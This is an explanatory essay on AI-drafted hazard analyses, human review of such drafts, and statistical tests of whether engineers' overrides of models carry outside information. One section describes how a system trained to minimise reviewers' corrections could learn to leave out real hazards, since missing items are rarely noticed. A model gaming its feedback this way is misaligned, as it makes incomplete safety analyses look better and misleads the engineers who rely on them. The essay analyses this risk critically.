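Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same piping drawing and compared their worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the expert worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid, so a worksheet can resemble an expert's even when most of its scenarios are invalid. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. If 37% of those were valid, a reviewer would keep 13 and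 reject 21. The safeguards were mostly procedures, so a reviewer would also have to think of other kinds. The models included GPT-4o, from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

In a week-long trial of a tool called HAZOP.AI, refining the model's instructions dramatically improved the results, according to The Chemical Engineer's *AI’s Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room*. The results still always included some invention, such as a failure that wasn't credible or a conclusion that the available information couldn't support.

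Results for STPA are also mixed. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone, failed to build on their own earlier answers, which is a serious weakness because each step in STPA depends on the one before. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites work by Charalampidou and colleagues in which about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT wrote needed expert correction. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, which covers car emergency braking and electricity demand management, concludes that ChatGPT may be inadequate without human intervention, but that a carefully designed process could outperform human experts.

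Asking a model again recovers some omissions. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) used up to four queries to extract the material for an STPA. The share of correct items that the model found levelled off at around 92%, while the share of false items kept growing. A later checking step that removes false items can't restore the missing 8%.

The largest comparison concerns cars. Under the standard ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether people could avoid the harm). A fixed table converts the ratings into a safety level, from QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough, up through A to D. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 industrial cases of cars producing unintended drive force and tested nine models on 1,000 of them.

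With three worked examples in the prompt, every model was nearly perfect at naming the people at risk. The best score for describing how the malfunction would lead to the hazardous event in the given situation was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues say the models generally did well at generating hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with that score. They found that the models failed mainly because they omitted important context and judged controllability poorly.

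The models also did badly at assigning safety levels. The best one matched the engineers' level in 53% of cases. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of level A to C cases they rated as QM from 14.9% to 41.0%. This error is dangerous because it would remove the special safety requirements for those hazards. Yet the model that reached 53% was writing out its reasoning. QM is common in the data, so choosing it more often may raise accuracy while missing more of the serious cases.

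### Why omissions are harder to notice

A reviewer who doubts an entry has a place to start, and can check it against the drawing, ask a colleague or look up the cited standard. If the draft omits a hazard, the reviewer has to think of it without any prompt from the draft.

Checking a draft also has a clear end. A reviewer with 34 scenarios to check knows when all 34 are done, and each correction is visible progress. Searching for a missing 35th might take all afternoon and produce nothing. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking, but nobody has measured this in safety engineering.

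Two people who list hazards separately can compare their lists to estimate how many hazards they both missed. Suppose one lists 20 hazards, the other lists 24, and 16 appear on both lists. The second person found 16 of the first person's 20, or 80%. If the second person also found about 80% of all the hazards, there are about 30 in total. The two lists contain 28 different hazards, so about two are missing. This estimate is probably too low, because hazards that one person overlooks are often hard for the other to see as well.

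The estimate fails completely if the second person starts from the first list. A reviewer who accepts all 20 hazards in an AI draft and adds one has a list of 21, with 20 shared between the two lists. The same calculation then gives a total of 20 × 21 / 20 = 21 hazards, as if none were missing.

### The Competence Shadow

Siddique argues that an AI draft can make the reviewer's own analysis worse, and calls this effect the competence shadow. The model has four parts, each with a number for how much of the reviewer's ability remains:

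- The draft's categories make other kinds of hazard harder to imagine (0.8).
- Checking the draft takes time away from looking for new hazards (0.3).
- Reviewers doubt hazards that the AI didn't find, and drop some of them (0.7).
- Managers see a draft appear in minutes and allow less time for the analysis (0.6).

Siddique supposes that an engineer working alone finds 85% of the safety issues and the AI finds 65%. The chance that a reviewer catches an issue the AI missed is then

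0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.086.

Together, the AI and the reviewer find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 68% of the issues, fewer than the engineer would find alone. Siddique compares this with three other ways of dividing the work:

| Division of work | Issues found |
|---|---|
| AI writes a draft and an engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then a lead analyst combines the results | 88% |
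| Engineers do the analysis and the AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| An engineer does the analysis first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

The paper also derives a bound for the first arrangement. Reviewing an AI draft is at least as good as working alone only if the AI's own share of issues found is at least

0.85 × (1 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 × 0.85) ≈ 0.84,

where 0.10 is the product of the four factors. The paper prints 0.74, but its formula gives 0.84, so the AI would have to be almost as good as the engineer.

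Every number in this model is an assumption. Siddique describes the four factors as illustrative and calls for experiments to measure them. Research on automation bias provides measured evidence that such effects exist, as does a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. But this evidence doesn't show how large the effects are in hazard analysis.

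The comparison is also uneven, because the 88% comes from three engineers and the 68% from one. By Siddique's formulas, three reviewers of an AI draft would find 73%, and one engineer working separately from the AI would find 84%, slightly less than the 85% assumed for an engineer alone. With three engineers working separately, the AI adds less than 0.2 percentage points.

Time matters as much as the order of work. The 90% assumes that the engineer who goes first has the full time available, while the 68% assumes that managers have cut the time by 40%. With that cut, going first gives about 67%, so its advantage disappears. With full time in both cases, going first gives 90% and reviewing a draft gives 70%.

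The model also leaves out invented hazards and the possibility that reviewers discard something the AI got right. A reviewer who has to reject 21 of 34 scenarios will probably reject some good ones too. Even so, writing a short list of hazards before opening the draft takes little effort and gives the reviewer something to compare the draft with. Siddique also suggests that independent assessors ask whether the reviewer or the AI listed hazards first, because the finished documents may look identical.

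### An alternative to reviewing everything

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, argues that putting a human reviewer after every AI contribution is cautious but incomplete. It doesn't by itself record what the reviewer checked or against which specification, and for some tasks a calculation is a better check. Tan's framework divides a project into small units of work and assigns each to one of five types:

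| Type | Who or what does the work | What controls acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| A | AI | A fixed software check against approved criteria |
| B | AI | A statistical test, calibrated on earlier cases |
| C | AI drafts, or a person works with AI advice | A named, authorised person |
| D | Established engineering software | Evidence that the software is valid for these inputs |
| E | Usually people, without AI | The existing process |

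Each unit also has a record of its requirement, its evidence and, where needed, what happens if the AI's work fails the check. Type B needs many similar cases, which a one-off design can't provide. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of accepted outputs break the criteria, engineers would need 299 accepted outputs with no violations.

Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 units. One was type A, six were type D and ten were type C. For the type A unit, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that generated the part's geometry. The result passed all 23 checks on the first attempt.

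A later stress calculation gave 246.5 megapascals in one component, little more than half the permitted 469. But a coarser mesh (the grid of small elements used in the calculation) had given 182.6, and a rule fixed in advance required the two figures to agree within 5%. The software therefore did not pass the component and left the question to an engineer. The rule was also incomplete, although it had been approved, because it allowed for unreliable stress peaks where the part was clamped but not at the other end, where the load entered.

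For a hazard analysis, the framework would spare reviewers some routine work. Software can confirm that every control action has its four entries and look up a car's safety level from the three ratings. But no program can confirm that a list of hazards is complete, so that judgement belongs in type C. For type C decisions, the framework guarantees only that an authorised person made or accepted the decision, and the problems Siddique describes remain. Tan also warns that if reviewers look only at what the automatic checks don't cover, nobody will examine anything that falls outside both.

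Tan designed and judged the wing analysis, which was a single run with no comparison to ordinary practice. It shows that engineers can apply the framework, but not whether it makes their work safer or faster.

### Training an AI system on corrections

Engineers' corrections could also improve the next draft. Developers already train language models on people's choices between answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose using clinicians' overrides in the same way. Their proposal is for chronic disease care and has no published test results, even in medicine, though they say validation is underway.

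If a clinician rejects a recommendation and does something else, the system treats this as evidence that the alternative was better:

probability of preferring the alternative = *σ*(*β* × (value of alternative − value of recommendation))

The function *σ* turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the values to fit the recorded choices. The weight *β* depends on the clinician's capability *κ*, which runs from 0 to 1 and can differ between areas of medicine:

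*β* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × *κ*

The weighting is meant to protect recommendations that are correct but difficult to carry out. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians reject a sound treatment because they have never started it themselves (*κ* = 0.2), and 15 experienced ones accept it (*κ* = 0.9). The treatment loses a plain count. In a simplified weighted vote with *β*₀ = 0.1 and *β*₁ = 1, the rejections count for 35 × 0.3 = 10.5 and the acceptances for 15 × 1.0 = 15, so the treatment wins. With *β*₀ = 0.5, the totals are 24.5 and 21 and it loses, so the protection depends on choosing the settings well.

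Singh and colleagues also separate overrides by their cause, because each calls for a different change. The engineering examples here are hypothetical:

| Cause of the override | What to change | Example from a hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | The system's inputs | The reviewer has seen cracked grout |
| Different judgement on the same facts | The values it has learned | The reviewer considers a leak more serious |
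| Lack of time or staff | Nothing | The reviewer postpones an entry |
| A local rule | The system's record of local rules | The site requires a second valve |
| Lack of skill or confidence | The estimate of the reviewer's capability, and perhaps the support offered | The reviewer deletes an unfamiliar software hazard |

Clinicians don't normally label their overrides this way, so the system has to infer the cause, and it may be wrong.

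### What training on corrections could teach

A system trained to avoid corrections could learn to leave out hazards that it should report. Suppose reviewers delete every false hazard but notice only one in ten missing ones. If a hazard has a 30% chance of being real, including it leads to an average of 0.7 corrections, and omitting it leads to 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. A model that minimised corrections would include only hazards with at least a 91% chance of being real. Reviewers would then make fewer changes, even though the analyses had become less complete.

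The system could also learn the reviewers' errors. Giving experts extra weight helps only if their mistakes differ, and Singh and colleagues warn that it amplifies any bias the experts share. Such an error can become permanent, because once the system stops suggesting a hazard, nobody can accept it, and there is no new data to show that dropping it was a mistake. Singh and colleagues recommend occasionally presenting suggestions that the system now rates as poor, and monitoring what it has stopped recommending.

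A correct objection is especially easy to outvote when few engineers raise it. If nine engineers with *κ* = 0.5 accept a draft and one with *κ* = 0.9 objects, the weighted vote with *β*₀ = 0.1 is 5.4 to 1.0 for acceptance. The method of estimating capability makes this worse, because it rates people as more capable when the system predicts their choices well. An engineer who correctly objects because of information the system lacks will be hard to predict, and may get less weight as a result.

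Singh and colleagues would check the trained system against what happened to patients, which can expose such mistakes within months. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a decision caused an outcome. Hazard analysts have far fewer outcomes to check against, because the accidents that matter most are rare. A safer approach is to keep each dissent with its reason and have someone investigate it before it is included in any average.

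### Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. To the same extent, they must also be able to decide not to use the system, understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and stop it safely.

These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU product-safety law. Like the pump software, a tool that only drafts hazard analyses for engineers probably falls outside the high-risk class.

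Where Article 14 does apply, the power to override helps an engineer who disagrees with something in the output. When the output leaves something out, the duty to make the system's limitations understandable is more useful. A provider could meet that duty partly by telling reviewers which kinds of hazard the system has missed in tests, so they know where to look first.

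## Testing whether overrides contain information the model lacks

Engineers who override a model may know something that it leaves out. Counting how many overrides turned out well can't establish this, because for most cautious overrides nobody knows what would have happened if the engineer had followed the model's recommendation.

Suppose a plant reviews 1,000 pumps in a year, and its log looks like this:

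| Software recommends | Engineer's decision | Pumps | Failures before the shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave in service | Leave in service | 900 | 18 |
| Leave in service | Remove | 60 | Unknown |
| Remove | Remove | 30 | Unknown |
| Remove | Leave in service | 10 | 1 |

The engineers made 70 overrides. A manager who counts only the ten with known results gets a success rate of 90%, or nine out of ten. The other 60 were removals whose results are unknown. Based on the log, the success rate for all 70 could be anywhere from 13% (9 out of 70), if every removal was needless, to 99% (69 out of 70), if every removal prevented a failure.

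Even the true rate would be a poor guide, because at the costs used earlier it can be worth removing a pump that would probably have lasted.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, state the problem of selective outcomes formally for judges who grant or refuse bail. Their notation also works for pumps. Let *Y*∗ be 1 if a pump would fail in service and 0 if it would last, and let *D* be 1 if the engineer leaves it in service and 0 if not. The log records only

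*Y* = *D* × *Y*∗,

which is 0 for every removed pump, whatever its condition. The software's visible failure rate therefore covers only the pumps that engineers left alone:

selection bias = failure rate if all 960 pumps had stayed in service − failure rate of the 900 that did

If 12 of the 60 removed pumps would have failed, the bias is 30/960 − 18/900, or about 1.1 percentage points. The bias is zero only if the removed pumps would have failed at the same rate as the others. An analyst who ignores it therefore assumes that the engineers' removals were no better than random, which the analysis was supposed to test.

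### Recovering some of the missing outcomes

Mechanics can open the 60 removed pumps and check the bearings for deep cracks. Many old bearings have cracks, so the mechanics should also open 60 similar pumps that came out on schedule, without knowing which pumps had worried an engineer. If 15 bearings in the first group have deep cracks and only three in the second do, the engineers were picking out worse bearings. The plant still wouldn't know how many of the 15 would have failed before the shutdown.

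Engineers who differ in how cautious they are can also fill in some of each other's missing outcomes. Suppose three engineers rotate through shifts, so that chance decides who reviews which pump. These are their results for pumps that the software would leave in service:

| Engineer | Share of pumps removed | Failure rate of the pumps left in service |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2.8% |
| B | 6% | 2.4% |
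| C | 10% | 2.0% |

The points lie on a straight line. Extending it to an engineer who removes nothing gives an estimated failure rate of 3.0% under the software's advice alone. For every 100 pumps that C reviews, 90 stay in service and 1.8 of them fail, compared with 3.0 if all 100 had stayed. C's ten removals therefore include about 1.2 pumps that would have failed, a rate of 12%, which is four times the average.

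C's choices are much better than random, but the software might have done even better if it had also removed ten pumps. Suppose that removing the ten with the highest predicted risk would have prevented 1.5 failures. Then the software is better than C at ranking pumps, and C's advantage over the original advice comes from being more cautious. Comparing the two at the same removal rate separates skill from caution. The method works only if the engineers get similar pumps, so it fails if the plant sends its worst pumps to its most experienced engineer.

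The cleanest evidence comes from judgements that nobody acts on. A drainage pump that has a spare and carries no hot liquid can stay in service whatever an engineer thinks of it, so the plant can ask for a forecast and wait to see whether it is right. Doing this with a pump that might scald someone would be irresponsible. The plant should collect the forecast before showing the software's recommendation, because an engineer who sees the recommendation and expects a review may follow the software less, as people in Almog's experiment did.

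### Swapping judgements between similar cases

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test that uses such forecasts. If two pumps look identical to the software, someone who relies only on the software's inputs can't tell which is more likely to fail. An engineer who can tell them apart must be using something else. The test works as follows:

1. For each case, record the model's inputs, the person's judgement and the outcome.
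2. Pair up cases with identical or nearly identical inputs, starting with the closest match and using each case once.
3. Count how many of the judgements were wrong.
4. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two judgements, leaving the inputs and outcomes where they are. Then count the errors again.
5. Repeat step 4 many times, always starting from the real judgements.

If *K* is the number of repetitions and *J* is the number that produced no more errors than the real judgements, then

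*p* = (*J* + 1) / (*K* + 1).

This *p*-value is roughly the chance that the judgements would do so well if the person had no outside information.

Suppose an engineer forecasts whether each of 120 drainage pumps will fail, and the plant leaves them all running. An analyst groups the pumps into 60 pairs. Swapping the two forecasts in a pair changes the number of errors only if exactly one pump failed and the engineer expected exactly one to fail. Suppose eight pairs meet this condition, and the engineer correctly predicted which pump would fail in seven of them.

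Eight coin tosses can land in 256 ways. Nine of those would leave at least seven pairs right: one with all eight right and eight with seven right. In 1,000 repetitions, about 35 would therefore match or beat the engineer, so

*p* ≈ 36 / 1,001 ≈ 0.036.

At the usual 5% significance level, the test indicates that the engineer has information the model lacks. This calculation counts every tie against the engineer. Alur and colleagues instead break ties at random, which would give a p-value of about 0.02 here, but counting every tie against the engineer is safer with so few pairs.

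The researchers tried the test on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Hospitals can estimate such patients' risk with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine inputs such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a forecast that the patient would need urgent treatment, die within 30 days or have to return. They then formed 1,000 pairs of patients, matching the two patients in each pair on all nine inputs. Swapping the decisions within pairs changed the number of errors in only 44 pairs, and the doctors' actual decisions were right in 42 of those (*p* < 0.001).

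### What a positive result means

The doctors had information that the score didn't include, but they weren't more accurate than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were correct. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct 60% of the time and would have missed 2% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 1% for the doctors.

An expert can know something an algorithm doesn't and still predict less accurately, as a simulation by Alur and colleagues shows. Their simulated expert knew a useful fact that the algorithm lacked but used all the available information crudely. The expert's average squared error was twice the algorithm's (2.67 versus 1.33), but the test still detected the outside information 94% of the time. A plant with engineers like this should look for a way to add what they know to the model's prediction, rather than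 let the engineers override it.

Engineers' extra information may help only in some cases. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, 2024) reports that, in an X-ray task, human judgement could improve an algorithm's predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and that researchers could identify such cases in advance. Similarly, engineers might improve a model's predictions for pumps on old foundations but not for pumps on new ones.

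A positive result doesn't identify the missing factor. In the hospital example, it might have been blood-thinning drugs, which make severe bleeding more likely and aren't part of the score. Someone would have to check that explanation separately before revising the model.

Close matches are also hard to find when a model has many inputs. If pump software reads hundreds of sensor channels, its data may contain no two pumps with nearly the same readings, and bad matches make the test unreliable. Alur and colleagues ran another simulation with only three inputs and 500 cases, in which the person had no outside information. When they forced every case into a pair, the test wrongly detected outside information every time.

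A plant could match pumps on the software's predicted risk instead. Alur and colleagues did this with the bleeding score and got much the same result as before. But an engineer can pass this version of the test by using the inputs better than the software does. Two pumps might both have a predicted risk of 1%, one because it runs hot and the other because it is old. If the software underrates heat, an engineer who knows this can tell that the hot one is more likely to fail, without any outside information. That is still worth discovering, but it means the software needs a better equation rather than another sensor.

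The test also assumes that the judgements don't affect the outcomes, so a plant can't simply run it on its maintenance log. Suppose an engineer correctly removes one pump from a pair and keeps the other, which later fails. The log shows no failure for the removed pump, so the test counts both judgements as wrong. An engineer who prevented many failures could score worse than someone guessing.

### College advisers and bail judges

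Two large studies, both from outside engineering, have examined whether decisions that people acted on reflected information the model lacked. Their findings seem to contradict each other.

*Discretion in the Loop* applied a version of the test at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk of dropping out and advisers decided how to help. The advisers logged 20 kinds of action, such as recommending a schedule or warning a student about slow progress. The study paired students who had similar records when they enrolled, then tested whether each kind of action predicted a student's grades that term or whether the student returned the next term.

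After a correction for the number of tests, five kinds of action showed evidence of outside information. These made up 5,615 of the 8,385 recorded actions, so the researchers estimate that advisers may have used outside information to target about 67% of their actions. The estimate is generous because it counts every action of those five kinds.

The link between advisers' actions and grades is also hard to interpret, since advice can change a student's results. An action might predict better grades because the adviser chose the right student or because the advice would have helped anyone. Three of the five actions predicted worse grades, perhaps because advisers gave extra attention to students already in trouble. Students who ask about next term's schedule probably intend to come back anyway. The researchers prove that data on the inputs, actions and outcomes alone can't distinguish expert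 targeting from these other explanations.

The researchers therefore read the advisers' notes, which contained many details that would be difficult to put in a database. One student, for example, needed classrooms close together because of a health condition. The notes make it plausible that advisers had outside information, but they don't make the 67% figure reliable. The researchers had no record of the software's predictions and matched students on data from enrolment, so an adviser who had only looked up last term's grades would have seemed to have information unavailable to an algorithm.

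Angelova and colleagues found a much less favorable result in a large US city's bail court. An algorithm predicted whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial, and recommended releasing or detaining them. The 62 judges in the study overrode it in 18% of 37,855 cases. The researchers couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but judges received cases more or less at random based on their shifts, so the researchers could compare them as described above for engineers A, B and C.

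About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rate, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. Without the comparison between judges, the estimated share who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%, depending on what the researchers assumed about the detained defendants.

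The better judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm at similar rates. To find out what set them apart, the researchers built a second algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions using only the information the first one had. The better judges outperformed the imitation, which suggests that they made good use of other information. The other judges did worse than the imitation, so what they added to it was mostly noise. A plant could compare its engineers with imitations of them if it had data on enough outcomes.

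Some of the noise came from recent events. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that after weaker judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they became less willing to release other, unrelated defendants. Their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points at its lowest. The better judges showed no such pattern. An engineer who suspects every pump after one has failed is making the same kind of mistake.

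These findings are compatible with the adviser study, which tested whether people's actions were related to outcomes in ways that the records couldn't explain. The bail study tested whether people beat an algorithm. The hospital doctors' actions did have that unexplained relationship to outcomes, but the doctors would arguably not have beaten an algorithm.

The 90% figure isn't a good estimate for engineers. The bail judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, whereas an engineer can go and look at the pump. Only about six of the 62 judges beat the algorithm, so *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, treats the evidence about what they did differently as suggestive. Among engineers too, an average can probably hide a few people whose overrides are valuable, and years of experience may not reveal who they are.

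### When failures are rare

Angelova and colleagues had too little data to rate individual judges reliably, even though misconduct was common, at roughly 16%. Serious engineering failures are much rarer. At one failure per 1,000 cases, 10,000 cases yield about 10 failures, though chance alone could make the number as low as 4 or as high as 17. If two equally skilled engineers split the cases evenly, one of them will have at least 7 of the 10 failures about a third of the time.

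The swapping test needs even more data, because each failure provides at most one useful pair. Suppose a fairly good engineer expects failure in 30% of the pumps that will fail but only 5% of those that will last. The engineer's judgements will differ between a failed pump and its healthy match about 32% of the time, so ten failures give about three useful pairs. Even if the engineer is right in all three, the *p*-value is only about 1 in 8. The plant would need about 25,000 cases to expect eight useful pairs, the number in the drainage-pump example.

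Weaker expertise takes more data to detect. Alur and colleagues simulated an expert who was right in 70% of useful pairs. The test detected the expertise about half the time with 20 pairs and about 80% of the time with 40. A negative result from three pairs is therefore almost no evidence that an engineer has nothing to add.

Plants can get more data by studying events that are more common than failures. One option is near misses, such as a pump that shuts itself down because of high vibration. If there are 30 near misses for every failure, 10,000 cases will yield about 300 near misses.

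However, engineers who worry about a pump will probably watch it more closely and report more near misses there, so they could pass the test without any insight. Automatic shutdowns are safer to count than reported near misses because they don't depend on who was watching. Near misses can also have different causes from failures. If most shutdowns come from air in the pipes and most serious failures come from cracked grout, an engineer who predicts shutdowns well may know nothing useful about grout.

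Inspections can provide a result for every pump. At a planned shutdown, mechanics could measure the wear on each bearing, and the analyst could test whether the engineer's forecasts predict it. Two pumps that both lasted can still be informative, because their bearings may be worn to different degrees. The mechanics should inspect every pump the same way, without seeing the forecasts, and the plant should decide beforehand what counts as serious wear. The plant would also need evidence that worn bearings fail sooner.

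A physical test can provide stronger evidence by causing the failure somewhere safe. Suppose a plant finds 20 pairs of pumps with matching inputs, where the engineer was worried about only one pump in each pair. Technicians remove a bearing from each pump and run all 40 on a test rig until they fail. If the bearing from the pump that worried the engineer fails first in 15 of the 20 pairs, the *p*-value is about 0.02. Those 40 bearings would be stronger evidence than the ten failures expected in 10,000 ordinary cases. Load tests on bridges likewise let engineers take a measurement in a day instead of waiting a long time for a rare collapse.

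The test may leave out the same factor as the model. Once a bearing is moved to a test rig, it no longer sits above cracked grout. If the grout hasn't yet damaged the bearing, it may last as long as the one it is compared with, and the engineer's worry will look baseless. To test that worry, technicians would have to reproduce the flexing baseplate on the rig or take their measurements at the pump.

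## From a recorded disagreement to a revised model

An override may reflect information that a model lacks, but the model won't improve until someone identifies that information and changes the right part of the model. The eight steps below are one way to do this. They combine practices from banking, medicine, spaceflight and interview research, and nobody seems to have tested them as a single procedure.

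This example uses the same cooling-water pump, six weeks before a shutdown. Removing it still costs $20,000 and a failure in service still costs $1,000,000, so removal breaks even at a 2% chance of failure. The pump restarted on Monday after a short stop, and an engineer standing nearby didn't like the sound.

### 1. Record the engineer's judgement first

Before opening the monitoring software, the engineer records a 6% chance that the pump will fail and a preference for removing it. The software then shows a 1% chance and recommends leaving the pump in service. The engineer lowers the estimate to 5% but still wants to remove the pump.

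The plant should keep both of the engineer's figures. The 5% alone doesn't show whether the engineer moved a fifth of the way towards the software's figure, as this one did, or started at 20% and moved most of the way.

Engineers should also record a judgement before seeing the recommendation for a random sample, perhaps one in ten, of the pumps that don't worry them. Otherwise, no one can tell whether engineers accept a recommendation because they agree with it or out of habit. Singh and colleagues give the example of a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them critically, so the acceptances are nearly uninformative.

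### 2. Log the case

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Vibration 2.1 mm/s, bearing 58 °C, motor current 41 A, water 31 °C |
| Model | Version 4.2 |
| Recommendation | 1% chance of failure, leave in service |
| Engineer's judgement | 6% before seeing the recommendation, 5% after; remove |
| Reason | "It sounded wrong after restart" |
| Confidence | Sure about the noise, unsure what it means |
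| What would change the engineer's mind | Hearing the same noise when similar pumps start |
| Action and outcome | To be completed |

The entry on what would change the engineer's mind is probably the most useful, because it names a test someone can run. The model version matters because the supplier may already have fixed the problem in a later version.

People who must give a reason for an override also need to know what a good reason looks like. The US Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) uses rules-based software to help staff decide disability claims, and staff must justify each override. *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026), by the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general, found that VBA had published no guidance on what a justification should contain. Staff made about 50,800 overrides in six months of 2024. Two of the five types of override accounted for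 26,600 of these, and the inspectors judged 9,900 (37%) of them to be unwarranted or badly justified.

In about 4,700 of those cases, the staff member was right to override the software but gave a poor reason, so a reviewer who discarded every badly explained override would lose many sound ones. Making staff choose a reason from a menu doesn't solve the problem either. They had to do this when they overrode warnings about unnecessary medical re-examinations, and about 75% of those overrides still failed the inspectors' test.

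### 3. Choose a safe interim action

The plant has to decide what to do with the pump during the investigation. A good interim action has little downside whichever side turns out to be right, and it preserves the evidence. Dismantling the pump immediately would be safe, but then nobody could restart it in place and listen to it.

Suppose the investigation will take two days. A 5% chance of failure over six weeks is about 0.12% a day if the risk is spread evenly, so leaving the pump running for two days has an expected cost of about $2,400. The standby pump has a 1% chance of failing over six weeks, or about $480 in expected cost over two days, and switching to it takes $300 of labour. By the engineer's estimate, switching saves about $1,600. If the software is right, the two pumps are equally risky and switching wastes only the $300, so the plant switches.

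### 4. Identify the source of the disagreement

A reviewer can now check the four possible sources of disagreement:

- **Range.** The water is at 31 °C, within the 5 to 40 °C that the supplier tested, so this isn't the problem.
- **Aims.** The software recommends removal only above 10%. It would therefore leave the pump in service even if it agreed with the engineer's 5%.
- **Error or inconsistency.** The engineer listens to unlabelled recordings of several restarts, twice, and picks out the same pump each time. That makes inconsistency unlikely, though not a mistake about what the noise means.
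- **Missing information.** The software ignores the first five minutes after a start, to avoid false alarms, so it had no data on the noise.

The reviewer provisionally records missing information as the main source of the disagreement and a difference in aims as a secondary one. Reviewers need written criteria for such judgements. VA OIG's inspectors sampled 24 overrides of one type and found all of them warranted, but VBA's own evaluation found only about 64% of that type accurate. If 64% were the true rate, the chance of all 24 being warranted would be about 1 in 45,000, so the two reviews probably used different standards or looked at different cases.

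A second opinion can help, especially from someone likely to disagree with the model. In *Doubting AI Predictions*, De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (2022) tested an algorithm for finding such people, using six physicians' assessments of 98 sets of medical images. The algorithm was trained on data from all six and estimated whose past decisions would push its prediction the other way. When the physicians were divided, the one it chose disagreed with the prediction 72% of the time, compared with 64% for a method that modelled each physician separately. The algorithm finds someone likely to disagree, but that person may be wrong.

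### 5. Find the evidence that would settle it

The comment "It sounded wrong after restart" doesn't yet describe something a sensor can measure. The engineer may be relying on tacit knowledge, and asking for a general rule about bad noises would probably produce a vague or false answer.

Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989), in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, describe an interview technique for this situation. It extends the critical incident technique, which J. C. Flanagan published in 1954, with questions about the cues an expert noticed and what seemed typical or unusual. Klein and colleagues report its use with fire commanders, paramedics, structural engineers and design engineers, among others. The interviewer asks about one real, non-routine event and goes over it several times, usually in four passes:

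| Pass | Sample questions | The engineer's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hear the story | What happened on Monday, from start to finish? | The pump restarted at 9:10 while I was standing beside it. |
| Build a timeline | When did you first notice something? What did you do next? | Within a minute. I went to listen to the pump next to it. |
| Go deeper | What exactly did you hear? What does a normal restart sound like? | A low rumble. It usually dies away in about ten seconds, and this one lasted over a minute. |
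| Ask "what if?" | Would you have worried if it had stopped after ten seconds? What would a new engineer have missed? | No. A new engineer would have noticed how loud it was, not how long it went on. |

The last two answers are the valuable ones. A programmer working only from "it sounded wrong" might have added a loudness alarm, which would not have addressed the actual concern.

Tests of the method's reliability mostly measure consistency, such as whether two analysts find the same decision points in an account, or whether an expert tells the same story again later. The plant can run a small version of the first test. If one analyst finds 10 cues in the transcript, another finds 12, and 8 are the same, they agree on 8 of 14 cues, or 57%. They should ask the engineer about the other 6 before anyone builds a sensor. But an expert can be consistently wrong about the reasons for a sound judgement,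 as Polanyi's subjects were. Memory also changes once people know the outcome, so the interview should take place before mechanics open the pump.

The rest of the work is measurement. Technicians clear the area, restart the pump for ten minutes and record it, then do the same for the plant's 11 other pumps of that type. The rumble turns out to lie between 20 and 60 hertz. The software analyses only frequencies above 500 hertz, where damaged bearings ring, so it would have missed the rumble even without the five-minute delay. The analysts define a new quantity:

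settling time = seconds after a start until vibration between 20 and 60 hertz falls below 2 mm/s

The figure is 70 seconds for this pump and between 5 and 14 seconds for the others. This also settles the test in the log, because similar pumps don't make the same noise. Mechanics then look under the baseplate and find cracked grout.

The engineer noticed something real, with a plausible cause, but one pump isn't enough to show whether a long settling time predicts failure. Suppose the company has recordings of 3,000 restarts at several plants and knows which were followed by a pump failure within six weeks. The analysts set aside the most recent 1,000 and work with the other 2,000, of which 40 were followed by a failure. Settling time was over 30 seconds in 16 of those 40 restarts (40%) and in 157 of the other 1,960 (8%), so long settling times were five times as common before a failure.

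### 6. Choose a revision

| Revision | When it is suitable | What it would mean here | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | The model lacks a factor that someone can measure | Add settling time | The analysts may fit it to one striking case |
| Narrower range of use | The model is unreliable in known conditions and nobody can fix it yet | Give no estimate for pumps on damaged grout | Engineers must decide more cases without help |
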